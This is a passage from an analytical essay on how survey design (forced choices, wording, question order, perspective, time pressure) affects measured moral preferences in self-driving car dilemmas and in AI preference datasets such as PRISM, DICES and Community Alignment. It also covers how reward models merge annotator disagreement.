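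Paulo and colleagues gave 102 online participants nine versions of such a dilemma. The potential victims were a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, or a child and an elderly person. Participants could save either one or choose an impartial rule, which was inaction, random choice or alternation, depending on the version. They chose inaction 76.1% of the time, random choice 67.0% and alternation 61.1% when each was offered.

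Every participant saw all three rules, so differences between participants can't explain the 15-point spread. In at least 15% of cases, someone who was willing to ignore personal features if the car stayed on course chose by age, status or gender when the impartial option was to alternate. Some of the support for inaction may also come from people who dislike making a car swerve into anyone, whatever they think about impartiality.

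The wording mattered much more for age than for gender:

| The third answer | Respondents | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | US and UK samples | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering the feature | 843 Americans | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Inaction, random choice or alternation | 102 online participants | 89.5% | 41.2% |

With the two more explicit wordings, 84.7% and 73.5% of people chose to ignore status, which put it between gender and age both times. The order therefore seems fairly robust, with people most willing to ignore gender, then status, then age. But the share who would ignore age depends heavily on how the third answer describes what the car will do. A researcher could report a large majority for ignoring age with one wording and a majority for sparing the young with another.

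The three studies differ in more than wording, and the last one had only 102 people. But its margin of error is at most about 10 points, and support for ignoring age was 20 points lower than in the study before it, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Leaving the decision to chance

Random choice has attracted more research than the other impartial rules. In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), De Freitas and Cikara asked how outraged people were by different ways of programming the cars. According to Paulo and colleagues' summary, people were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by cars that chose victims at random, even when they didn't favor that group. Paulo and colleagues think people accept a random choice because it is impartial, not because they like randomness. That would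 explain why even more people accept inaction.

Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested whether people would still leave a decision to chance when doing so clearly risked a larger loss. Students in a German laboratory earned an average of about €8.70 each by doing a tedious task. Some then had to decide who in their group would lose these earnings. They could take the money from one person, take it from two people, or let a computer choose between these two outcomes with equal probability.

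Taking the money from one person does the least harm, but many students had the computer choose at random: 34.6% when the decision was hypothetical and 46% when people really lost their money. With only about 50 people making each kind of decision, that difference could easily be chance. Still, the results suggest that people don't randomize only because nothing depends on their answer.

Choosing at random might also be a way to avoid responsibility. To check, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to divide 100 points for morality among three people who had made the three possible decisions. Half of them gave the most points to the person who had let the computer choose, and 45.8% gave the most to the person who had taken money from only one. Many people evidently see randomizing as the right thing to do. The ratings can't show why the original students randomized, though, since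 people may admire a choice that was made to avoid responsibility.

The third study turned to life-and-death decisions and surveyed Americans. A car could kill one pedestrian, kill two, or decide at random, and 30.6% of 389 people wanted it to decide at random, which would kill 1.5 people per accident on average instead of one. In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues had suspected that support for equal treatment might disappear once people understood that random choice would often kill the larger group, but nearly a third of these respondents still supported it.

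Randomizing was more popular when the best outcome was less obvious. Another 372 Americans considered a hospital algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two COVID-19 patients. One was 50 with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. Of the respondents, 51.1% chose the random draw.

People may consider random choice fair and still not want a machine to use it. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* surveyed 330 people, who saw random choice as the most just and morally right, but slightly more said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules. Asking only one of these questions would have given a different impression of what people want.

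### What undecided people do when they have to choose

Some people who would pick a third answer are undecided rather than committed to equal treatment. The two options may seem too similar to them, or each may be better in some respect. Analysts often assume that such people choose randomly when forced to choose, and that their answers therefore cancel out.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol use and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient in each of 15 questions. Another group of 62 could also choose to let a coin flip decide.

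Participants who could choose a coin flip picked the more popular patient in each pair 581 times, the less popular one 74 times and the coin 275 times. If those who chose the coin would otherwise have split evenly between the patients, the more popular patients should have received 77% of the choices in the group without the coin. If they would have divided in the same way as everyone else, the figure should have been 89%. It was 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions. By the same arithmetic as for Bigman and Gray's survey, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient.

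Undecided people can therefore change who wins. In an example from the paper, 16 people vote 10 to 6 for X over Y. When they can also vote for indecision, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and indecision gets 7. Y leads among people with a definite preference, and X won the first vote only because six of the seven undecided voters chose X.

McElfresh and colleagues also modeled how indecision turns into a choice. In one of their models, people want a coin flip when the patients seem too similar. If d is how much more deserving a person finds patient A than patient B, and λ is the person's readiness to flip a coin, then:

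P(coin) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^−d)

P(A) = e^d / (e^λ + e^d + e^−d)

If d is 0.5 and λ is 1.5, this person asks for the coin 67% of the time, picks A 24% of the time and picks B 9% of the time. If the coin is unavailable, the person in the model will pick A 73% of the time if they reconsider until one patient seems better, but 58% of the time if they pick blindly whenever they are undecided. Their values and level of indecision are the same in both cases, but their forced answers differ by 15 percentage points.

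No single explanation of indecision covered everyone. In a second survey, where each person compared 40 pairs, the model above was the best fit for 27% of the people who ever used the coin. For another 21%, the best fit was a model in which people ask for a coin flip when both patients seem deserving. People choose the coin flip for different reasons, so it is hard to decide how to count those answers.

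Forced answers can also give weight to differences that most people consider trivial. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less, but when they could flip a coin, most did. An allocation system that learned from the forced choices would systematically disadvantage people for one extra drink a week. Requiring annotators to prefer one of two equally good chatbot answers can likewise give weight to trivial differences.

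*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models dilemmas about who should receive a kidney and included the option to flip a coin. The models rarely chose the coin flip, and did so far less often than people did. If the study had offered only two answers, it would not have shown this difference.

### How tie-breaking can create a national difference

In a forced choice, people who want a feature ignored still have to pick a side. They may go with a slight sympathy or with the answer they think is expected of them. If these habits vary between countries, the results can show a national difference even where people agree about what cars should do.

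The share of people who spare the young in a forced choice is:

forced share = share who would spare the young + (share who want age ignored × tie-breaking rate)

The tie-breaking rate is how often people who want age ignored end up sparing the young. The table applies the formula to three invented countries where nobody wants to favor the old.

| | Want age ignored | Would spare the young | Tie-breaking rate | Forced choice reports |
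|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 20% | 70% | 76% |
| Country B | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Country C | 48% | 52% | 50% | 76% |

People in A and B hold identical views about whether age should count but appear 16 points apart. A and C look identical, although most people in C want cars to favor the young and most people in A don't. The 70% tie-breaking rate is not extreme, since the kidney study implies about 71% and Bigman and Gray's question about age implies 96%.

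The gaps in the Moral Machine data are smaller than the one between A and B. Suppose 80% of people in both the United States and China wanted age ignored and the rest would spare the young. If the people who wanted age ignored, when forced to choose, spared the young 68% of the time in the United States and 59% in China, the results would match the recorded shares of 74% and 67%. Nobody has measured those rates, so this is only a possible explanation.

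A defender of forced choice could answer that a tie-breaking habit is also a preference, so if most people would reluctantly save the child, perhaps the car should too. This argument is good if the car must decide by age whom to kill. But a car can stay on course instead, and people who want age ignored may prefer that to having a machine act on their reluctant choice. Knowing which way people lean is still useful, because it suggests that a rule favoring children would meet less resistance than one favoring the elderly, including from people who would rather have neither.

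Countries may also break ties differently because of real cultural differences, such as how much sympathy people feel for the old. But these differences are much narrower than a disagreement about whether machines should rank people by age. Two countries that both want age ignored can adopt the same rule for cars, even if their citizens would choose differently when forced to pick between the young and the old.

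### Comparing countries with a third answer

Support for sparing the young, women or doctors therefore depends heavily on the question format. National differences could still persist with a better format. No published study seems to have compared countries using the same questions about age, gender or status while letting people answer that the feature shouldn't count.

Bigman and Gray surveyed people in the United States and Britain but reported their answers together. They acknowledged that preferences may vary across cultures and argued only that the Moral Machine's format is poor at detecting a wish for equality in any culture. The Moral Machine's sliders might allow a much broader comparison, but the team did not break down the results by country in its reply.

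Bodenschatz and colleagues compared Germany with the United States. They expected Americans to be less willing to randomize because utilitarian philosophy has influenced Anglo-American culture. The shares willing to randomize were close, at 34.6% of the German students who made hypothetical decisions and 30.6% of the Americans who considered the car. But the Germans were deciding about money in a laboratory and the Americans about deaths in an online survey, so the difference in task could have hidden a difference between the countries.

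Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) came closest to a direct test in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. They asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan which kind of self-driving car they would want to buy: one that always saves pedestrians, one that always saves its occupants, one that always saves the larger group, or one that chooses at random between occupants and pedestrians. Most British respondents wanted a car that prioritized saving the most lives or their own family members, while the Japanese respondents preferred one that saved pedestrians.

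So a national difference can remain when people have a way to avoid taking sides. The survey didn't cover personal features, so it can't settle the matter for age or gender. Choosing a car that picks victims at random is also a bigger commitment than saying that a distinction shouldn't count. Both samples were volunteers from online platforms, a different one in each country.

A better test would repeat Bigman and Gray's random split in every country, giving half of the respondents the forced choice and the other half a third option to treat people alike. Answers from the second group would show how many people in each country want age to count. Comparing the two groups would give each country's tie-breaking rate, so researchers could work out how much of a gap between countries comes from different views and how much from different ways of breaking ties.

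## Wording, question order and the scenario presented

Support for ignoring age fell when Bigman and Gray reworded the third answer. A change in wording affects the gap between two countries only if it shifts responses more in one country than in the other.

In this invented example, respondents say whether a car should always save the larger group. The table gives two possibilities for country B.

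| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Country B, if equally sensitive | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Country B, if less sensitive | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

If the countries are equally sensitive to wording, A is 10 points ahead with either wording. If B is less sensitive, A is 10 points ahead with wording 1 and 5 points behind with wording 2. A survey that uses only one wording can't show which case applies. Researchers need to test both wordings in both countries and compare how far the answers shift in each. The shifts differ by 0 points in the first case and 15 in the second.

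Equal sensitivity is harder to define than the table suggests. Suppose opinions in each country follow a bell curve and a new wording pushes everyone half a standard deviation towards yes. Support rises from 50% to 69% in an evenly divided country, but only from 90% to 96% in a country where most people already agreed. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 27 even though the wording moved everyone equally. Different starting levels can therefore explain modest changes in a gap, but they can't easily explain a reversal.

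### How much wording and order change moral judgments

The best-known framing effect comes from a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain program was the choice of 72% of participants when the options were worded in terms of lives saved, but of 22% when the same options were worded in terms of deaths.

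Most framing effects on moral judgments are much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When separate groups saw the two wordings, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the journals, and a correction that fills them in reduced the average to 0.22. An effect of 0.50 would raise support from 50% to about 70%, and an effect of 0.22 would raise it to about 60%.

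The effects were about the same for students and other people, and for online and laboratory studies. This is mildly reassuring for comparisons between samples, but the analysis didn't compare nationalities. McDonald and colleagues also note that an average effect can't show whether everyone shifts a little or a few people shift a lot. If some people are much more susceptible, the average answer will shift more in countries with more of them.

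Some psychologists doubt that the two descriptions of the disease programs are equivalent. People may hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", in which case it is reasonable to choose differently. The effect would then reflect interpretation rather than bias. It is a problem for a survey either way, because respondents were not all answering the question the researcher had in mind.

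Question order matters as well. In one version of the trolley problem, flipping a switch diverts a runaway railcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of such cases changed people's judgments, and that it affected professional philosophers about as much as everyone else. Later studies confirmed this, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous.

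In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of each group wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider other ways of describing the case. Even so, 24% of respondents rated pushing and switching as morally equal when the switch came first, and 45% did when the push came first. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly too, while people who have accepted the switch mostly still condemn the push.

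Neither the delay nor expertise reduced the effect. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equal when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. This gap was larger than among other philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The same study asked about disasters like Tversky and Kahneman's, which gives a real version of the invented table. The figures are the shares who chose the risky program in the first such scenario they saw:

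| | Described by deaths | Described by lives saved | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |
| Gap between groups | 4 points | 11 points | |

The wording changed which program most people favored in both groups but had little effect on the comparison between them. Other academics favored the risky program slightly more with either wording, and the size of the shift between wordings differed by seven points between the groups, which was well within chance. So a question can give a poor estimate of how many people favor something but a fair estimate of how two groups differ. But nearly all of these respondents were highly educated Americans, and people from different countries may not respond so similarly.

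Researchers can limit the effect of question order on comparisons between groups by shuffling the questions, so that each group sees the same mixture of orders. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect on any one person. An annotator may still judge a mildly rude chatbot answer leniently just after rating a vicious one.

### Answering as a passenger or a pedestrian

Strictly defined, a framing effect comes from describing the same facts in different words. Telling respondents that they are inside the car does more than change the wording, because it gives them a personal stake.

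*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that used drawings adapted from the Moral Machine. In the last one, 128 people in a Danish laboratory answered 28 dilemmas three times, as an observer, a passenger and a pedestrian. When they had time to think, they sacrificed the pedestrians in 58% of dilemmas as passengers and in 43% as pedestrians. The same people answered in both roles, so the 15-point difference can't come from different moral outlooks.

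In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) found similar self-protection in four experiments with nearly 1,400 people in Germany. In one experiment with a single life on each side, most pedestrians and observers wanted to sacrifice the passenger, but most passengers didn't. As the number of lives on one side grew, people in every role became more willing to save the larger group, even if it meant their own death. Perspective could change the majority view when the numbers were close, but people broadly agreed when one group was much larger. A fifth experiment, which used indirect questioning to keep individual answers secret, gave no sign that people had only been trying to look selfless.

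The effect of perspective also depends on who else is in danger. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) tested this with virtual reality and simpler animations. People who saw the scenario from a pedestrian's viewpoint preferred to endanger the car's occupants rather than themselves, but they did not favor themselves over other pedestrians. Selfishness would predict self-protection in both cases, so some of these people may have thought that the car's users should bear the risk.

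*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of perspective. Its 406 participants saw still pictures drawn from one of three viewpoints and could also answer "no preference". Those shown the passenger's view wanted the car to swerve away from the pedestrians 63.3% of the time, and those shown the pedestrian's view 63.5%. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that earlier results depended on the immersiveness of virtual reality, and conclude that surveys with pictures deserve limited trust. But Frank's and Mayer's teams also used still pictures and did find an effect, so people don't need virtual reality to take a perspective. Mayer's team reminded respondents of their role under every picture, which may have made it harder to ignore.

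The perspective people take can also create differences between countries. In six online studies, Frank and colleagues found that observers answered much as passengers did, and suggested that this was because most observers often used cars. If people without instructions imagine themselves in the role they know best, a country where most people drive could give different answers from one where most people walk, even if both agreed about what car users and pedestrians owe each other. The difference might shrink if the survey gave everyone the same role.

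### Time pressure and details of the picture

Frank and colleagues also varied how long people had to answer. In their first study, 21.5% of those with a five-second limit sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with 30 seconds. They attribute the difference to a gut reaction against harming an innocent pedestrian, which weakens as people deliberate.

The size of that difference is uncertain. The software didn't enforce the time limits, so the team removed people in the fast group who took more than seven seconds and people in the slow group who took less. This cut the sample by about a quarter and undid some of the benefit of random assignment. Someone who immediately knew that the pedestrian should live would be kept in the fast group but removed from the slow one, so the comparison was partly between quick and slow thinkers.

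The Danish experiment enforced its time limit and excluded no participants. When taking an observer's perspective, participants chose to sacrifice the pedestrians 39% of the time under time pressure and 50% of the time without it. Tolmeijer and colleagues used a less strict limit of 15 seconds, and the share of answers in favor of swerving rose only from 61% to 64%. The effect is in the same direction across these studies and seems to be moderate.

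Moral Machine visitors answered at their own pace. If visitors from one country hurried more than others, their answers might lean further towards saving pedestrians. Haste would then strengthen that preference, unlike random clicking, which weakens every preference.

Small details in a picture can affect people's answers as much as time pressure. In one study by Frank and colleagues, people were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed at a red light than one who used a crosswalk properly. The team had expected the opposite and suspected that people thought the red light was for the car. In the Danish experiment, the drawing showed a green light for the car and red lights for pedestrians, and crossing on red more than tripled the odds that people would sacrifice the pedestrian. The samples also differed, but a misread traffic light is the simplest explanation for the reversal.

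People also protected a lone passenger more when the drawing showed the passenger in the back seat. A person in the front seat may look more responsible for the car, even though nobody was driving in either picture.

### A test in Britain and Japan

Takaguchi and colleagues varied the scenario in both countries, so their survey allows a direct check for whether the effects were unequal across the two. Respondents first chose which self-driving car to buy. They chose again while imagining that a young family member would often be a passenger, and a third time while imagining that the family member would often be a pedestrian.

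| Car chosen, and what respondents imagined | Britain | Japan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves pedestrians, no family member mentioned | 23.4% | 56.9% | 33.5 points |
| Saves pedestrians, family member often on foot | 50.0% | 74.3% | 24.3 points |
| Saves occupants, no family member mentioned | 23.4% | 15.6% | 7.8 points |
| Saves occupants, family member often in the car | 57.0% | 40.2% | 16.8 points |

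People in both countries moved towards protecting the family member, but the British moved about nine points further each time. Mentioning a relative on foot therefore narrowed the gap in support for saving pedestrians, while mentioning a relative in the car doubled the gap in support for saving occupants. With samples this small, a nine-point difference is close to what chance could produce, and the different starting levels explain part of it, so the evidence that the British respond more strongly to the mention of a relative is at best suggestive.

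The direction of the national difference was more stable. Japanese respondents were more likely to choose the car that saves pedestrians, and British respondents the one that saves occupants, whether or not the question mentioned a relative. Takaguchi and colleagues mention lower car ownership in Japan as one possible reason. But when respondents in both countries imagined a relative as a pedestrian, which gave them a more similar stake, about three quarters of the original gap remained.

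The figures also show why comparing countries across separate surveys is risky. Comparing British answers about a relative on foot with Japanese answers to the plain question would give a gap of 7 points in support for saving pedestrians. If the two countries' questions were swapped, the gap would be 51 points.

Everyone answered the plain question first, then the one about a passenger and then the one about a pedestrian, a weakness that would have been easy to avoid. Some people may have changed their answer because a second question seemed to call for a different one, and that tendency could vary between countries. Giving separate groups different questions, or shuffling the order, would have separated this effect from the effect of the scenario.

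### One accident or every accident

Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that people's answers to Moral Machine scenarios can't settle how a manufacturer should program its cars, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." Visitors to the Moral Machine see one car about to hit particular people, but a manufacturer's program will run in every car it sells.

Jaques's argument depends on effects that appear only when a choice becomes a rule. Someone looking at a single picture might choose to have the car swerve away from a child and into an old man. If every car did this, Jaques argues, a supermarket parking lot would be safe for children who dart about and deadly for the elderly, who would lose access to public places. Similarly, if cars always swerved onto the sidewalk to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road, which defeats the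 purpose of a sidewalk.

Jaques applies the same reasoning to people who cross illegally. A policy of sparing the person who obeyed the signal amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking, even though that choice may seem fair in a single accident. The preference for people who cross legally also persisted on the Moral Machine's sliders and in Bigman and Gray's second study. This does not answer Jaques, because participants were not asked in either case to consider what the rule would do over time.

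Each visitor to the Moral Machine judged one accident at a time, without considering how pedestrians would change their behavior. Averaging the answers can't add that information, even if, as a defender could argue, an average over millions of different accidents already resembles a rule.

A different objection to the parking-lot example is that it assumes cars are often unable to stop. If unavoidable collisions are extremely rare, old people would have little reason to stay at home. But the rule would still place the remaining risk on them, and Jaques's question about who would systematically lose from a policy doesn't depend on how many people lose. She often prefers to change the street, with guardrails, better crosswalks and clear sightlines, so that such choices arise less often.

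Jaques's argument is about which question researchers should ask. It doesn't show that people would answer the two questions differently, and the evidence on that is indirect. When Bigman and Gray asked which of two cars should be allowed on the road, about 90% of people chose the one that ignored personal features, as Jaques would expect from people thinking about policy. Kallioinen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who programmed a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than people who drove in a simulator.

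Takaguchi and colleagues asked people which car they would buy and which program all cars should have. In Britain, support for saving the most lives rose from 45.7% for their own car to 55.3% for all cars. In Japan, support for saving pedestrians barely changed, from 56.9% to 54.6%. Respondents in the two countries still favored different programs for all cars, so the difference wasn't just about what people wanted for themselves. But the survey didn't describe each rule's long-run consequences, so it doesn't fully answer Jaques's objection.

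Answers to questions about general principles can also be unstable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether saving several people by harming someone face to face is morally better than, worse than or the same as saving them by harming someone less directly. Of those who had earlier read about dropping a person through a trapdoor, 32% said face-to-face harm was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing a person by hand.

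### What simplified dilemmas leave out

Respondents in most of these studies know who will die, and they have only two options. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that neither is true of real cars. A car estimates what is ahead, the situation changes as it moves, and it may be able to brake or steer in many ways. Most of its decisions are much less dramatic, such as how far to slow down for pedestrians who might step into the road. These decisions trade safety against speed and convenience.

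The people in the dilemmas are just as simplified. Jaques points out that a picture of a doctor or a homeless person shows almost nothing about that person's character or conduct, and that a car could not reliably identify either kind of person.

Defenders of the method answer that its simplicity makes it useful. If two dilemmas differ in only one respect and people answer them differently, that shows the difference matters to them. Mayer and colleagues, Kallioinen and colleagues and *How does the method change what we measure?* all present such dilemmas as a way to find out which values conflict, and deny that they are blueprints for cars. Kallioinen and colleagues add, following earlier work, that the conflicts can be interpreted statistically. Self-driving cars might reduce deaths overall while making a larger share of the victims pedestrians, and a society has to decide whether that is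 acceptable even if no car ever faces a trolley problem.

This reply works only if a consideration has a similar effect when other details of the scenario change. Tolmeijer and colleagues' data allow a small check. Support for swerving was higher when the car had a red light than when it had a green one, by 15 points if pedestrians outnumbered passengers, 11 points if the numbers were equal and 13 points if there were fewer pedestrians. The light mattered about as much to respondents each time, so a simpler dilemma would have measured its effect fairly well.

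The effect of time pressure was less consistent. When Frank and colleagues asked people to imagine being the pedestrian, having more time raised the share willing to sacrifice themselves from 17% to 24% with one passenger in the car, and from 4% to 60% with two. Each group may have had as few as about 50 people, and the problem with exclusions applies here too, but such a large difference suggests that an effect measured in one dilemma may not carry over to another that looks almost the same.

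Evidence is missing on whether uncertainty changes answers by a similar amount in every country. People in two countries could weigh deaths that are certain to happen differently and still agree on how much space a car should give a cyclist, or the reverse. One survey has asked people in eight countries about ordinary traffic risks, and such questions address this more directly than another set of fatal dilemmas would.

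## How preference datasets record disagreement about AI outputs

In the studies of self-driving cars, researchers wrote both the dilemmas and the possible answers. In a preference dataset, annotators often write the questions and a language model writes the answers, so researchers have less control over what each person judges. Researchers still choose the models, the instructions, the scale and the rule for merging ratings, and each of these choices can add or remove disagreement.

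### From prompt to label

For the helpful-and-harmless dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, annotators talked to a language model and picked one of two replies at each step. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators. Only one person judged each prompt, so the dataset doesn't show whether another annotator would have picked the other reply. The published data also don't show which annotator judged each prompt.

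Later datasets keep each person's ratings separate. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant could not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn. Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not influence the ratings.

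*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the part called DICES-350, 123 Americans each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations, answering "no", "yes" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. The team then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

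Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked the best of four answers, sometimes to their own prompts and sometimes to prompts that others also received.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans how harmful it would be for an AI to respond helpfully and accurately to a prompt, but did not show them any AI answers. A language model had written the prompts in eleven grades, from benign to clearly dangerous. An algorithm then picked 150 of them, with a target of 64% from the three middle grades, where the team expected people to disagree.

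*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers more countries than most datasets of this kind, though it is about social media comments rather than AI outputs. In 21 countries, 4,309 people each rated how offensive 40 English comments were.

| Dataset | What people judge | Answer format | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Two replies in their own conversation | Pick one | 1 |
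| PRISM | Up to four replies in their own conversation | Slider, 1–100 | 1 |
| DICES-350 | The last reply in a ready-made conversation | No, yes or unsure to 16 questions | 104 |
| Community Alignment | Four replies to their own or a shared prompt | Pick one | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| PluriHarms | A ready-made prompt | Slider, 0–100 | 100 |
| D3CODE | A social media comment | Five-point scale | At least 24 |

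### Merging the ratings

Researchers usually reduce these ratings to one label or score. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) did this for DICES by counting a reply as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of the questions. The rule is cautious, but it magnifies small differences in how readily people say yes. Suppose two groups both consider a reply harmless, but one group wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions and the other to 3%. If the mistakes are independent, 15% of the first group and 39% of the second will count as calling the reply unsafe. Real mistakes probably cluster in a few raters, which would make the gap smaller.

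Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a score r and predicts how often people will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If annotators split 60 to 40 in favor of A, the best-fitting difference is:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Like the Moral Machine's AMCEs, this figure combines how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it. A value of 0.41 fits both a population in which everyone would pick A 60% of the time and one in which 60% of people would always pick A and 40% would always pick B. A reward model trained on comparisons that don't record who made them can't distinguish these populations.

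Taking a majority vote before training makes the split look less even. With five annotators per prompt, A wins the vote 68% of the time, and the fitted difference rises from 0.41 to 0.77. With hundreds of annotators, A wins nearly every vote, and the difference grows as far as the training procedure allows. A larger panel therefore makes the reward model more confident even though people are just as divided.

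The last stage of training widens the gap because the language model learns to produce whatever scores higher. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. In the standard formula, a score difference of 0.41 then multiplies the odds of A by about 58, so the trained model gives A 98% of the time. A developer may want this if everyone has to get the same answer, but users would not guess from the model's answers that 40% of annotators preferred B.

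A single score per answer can also hide a disagreement completely. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although every annotator has a firm ranking.

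### When people choose their own topics

PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so two of them rarely rated the same thing. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

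A difference between two groups' ratings may come from what each group talked about with the model. Suppose everyone gives a model 40 points when it discusses abortion and 70 when it plans a trip. If half the conversations in country A and a tenth of those in country B are about abortion, and the rest are about trips, the model averages 55 points in A and 67 in B. The averages differ by 12 points even though people in both countries would rate the same conversation identically.

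Models' rankings in PRISM varied by type of conversation and by participants' region. The small open model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Kirk and colleagues compared participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation, but people could still choose different topics within a type. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants produced quite different rankings.

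To hold the topic constant, the team looked for clusters of nearly identical opening messages. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within such clusters, so topic choice can't explain all of the disagreement. But these participants may not have read the same answers, because the models they saw varied.

DICES and PluriHarms avoid the problem by giving everyone the same items. But the researchers choose the subjects, so such a dataset can't show that Americans are more likely than others to ask a chatbot about abortion.

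### Candidate answers that are too alike

Annotators can only express a preference that the available answers allow. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that appeals to their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, both kinds of annotator will probably pick the best-written one, and the dataset will record them as agreeing.

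To find out how often this happens, the team first measured what people want. It prepared replies to 60 everyday requests, then asked 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries to choose among them. Most of the replies differed along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on individual autonomy ("self-expression").

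In every country, people's choices spread widely along both dimensions, from traditional to secular and from survival-oriented to self-expressive. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. A set of four answers sampled in the usual way contained a survival-oriented answer 30% of the time and a traditional one 15% of the time, so an annotator with traditional values would usually have no traditional answer to pick.

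Some of the spread among people must be chance. Each participant saw 20 requests, about seven per dimension. People who chose at random among the prepared replies would have scores averaging 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Many of them would look moderately traditional or secular without holding either view. The models' answers were still much less varied than the replies people chose, but 41% is only a rough estimate of the share of people the models suit.

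The team's training experiment gives stronger evidence that similar answers hide preferences. The team replaced the annotators with an AI judge that chose the answer closest to one particular value, such as traditionalism, and then trained language models on those choices. When the judge chose among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained models expressed the value more strongly than their untrained versions in only slightly more comparisons than chance would predict. When it chose among answers that a single model had deliberately made diverse, the trained models expressed the value more strongly in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The judge made some mistakes, but it applied the same value in both cases, so changeable preferences can't explain the difference.

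In PRISM, the opening answers in a conversation came from different models. Later answers came in pairs from one model and were more alike in style and content, and participants scored them closer together than the opening answers.

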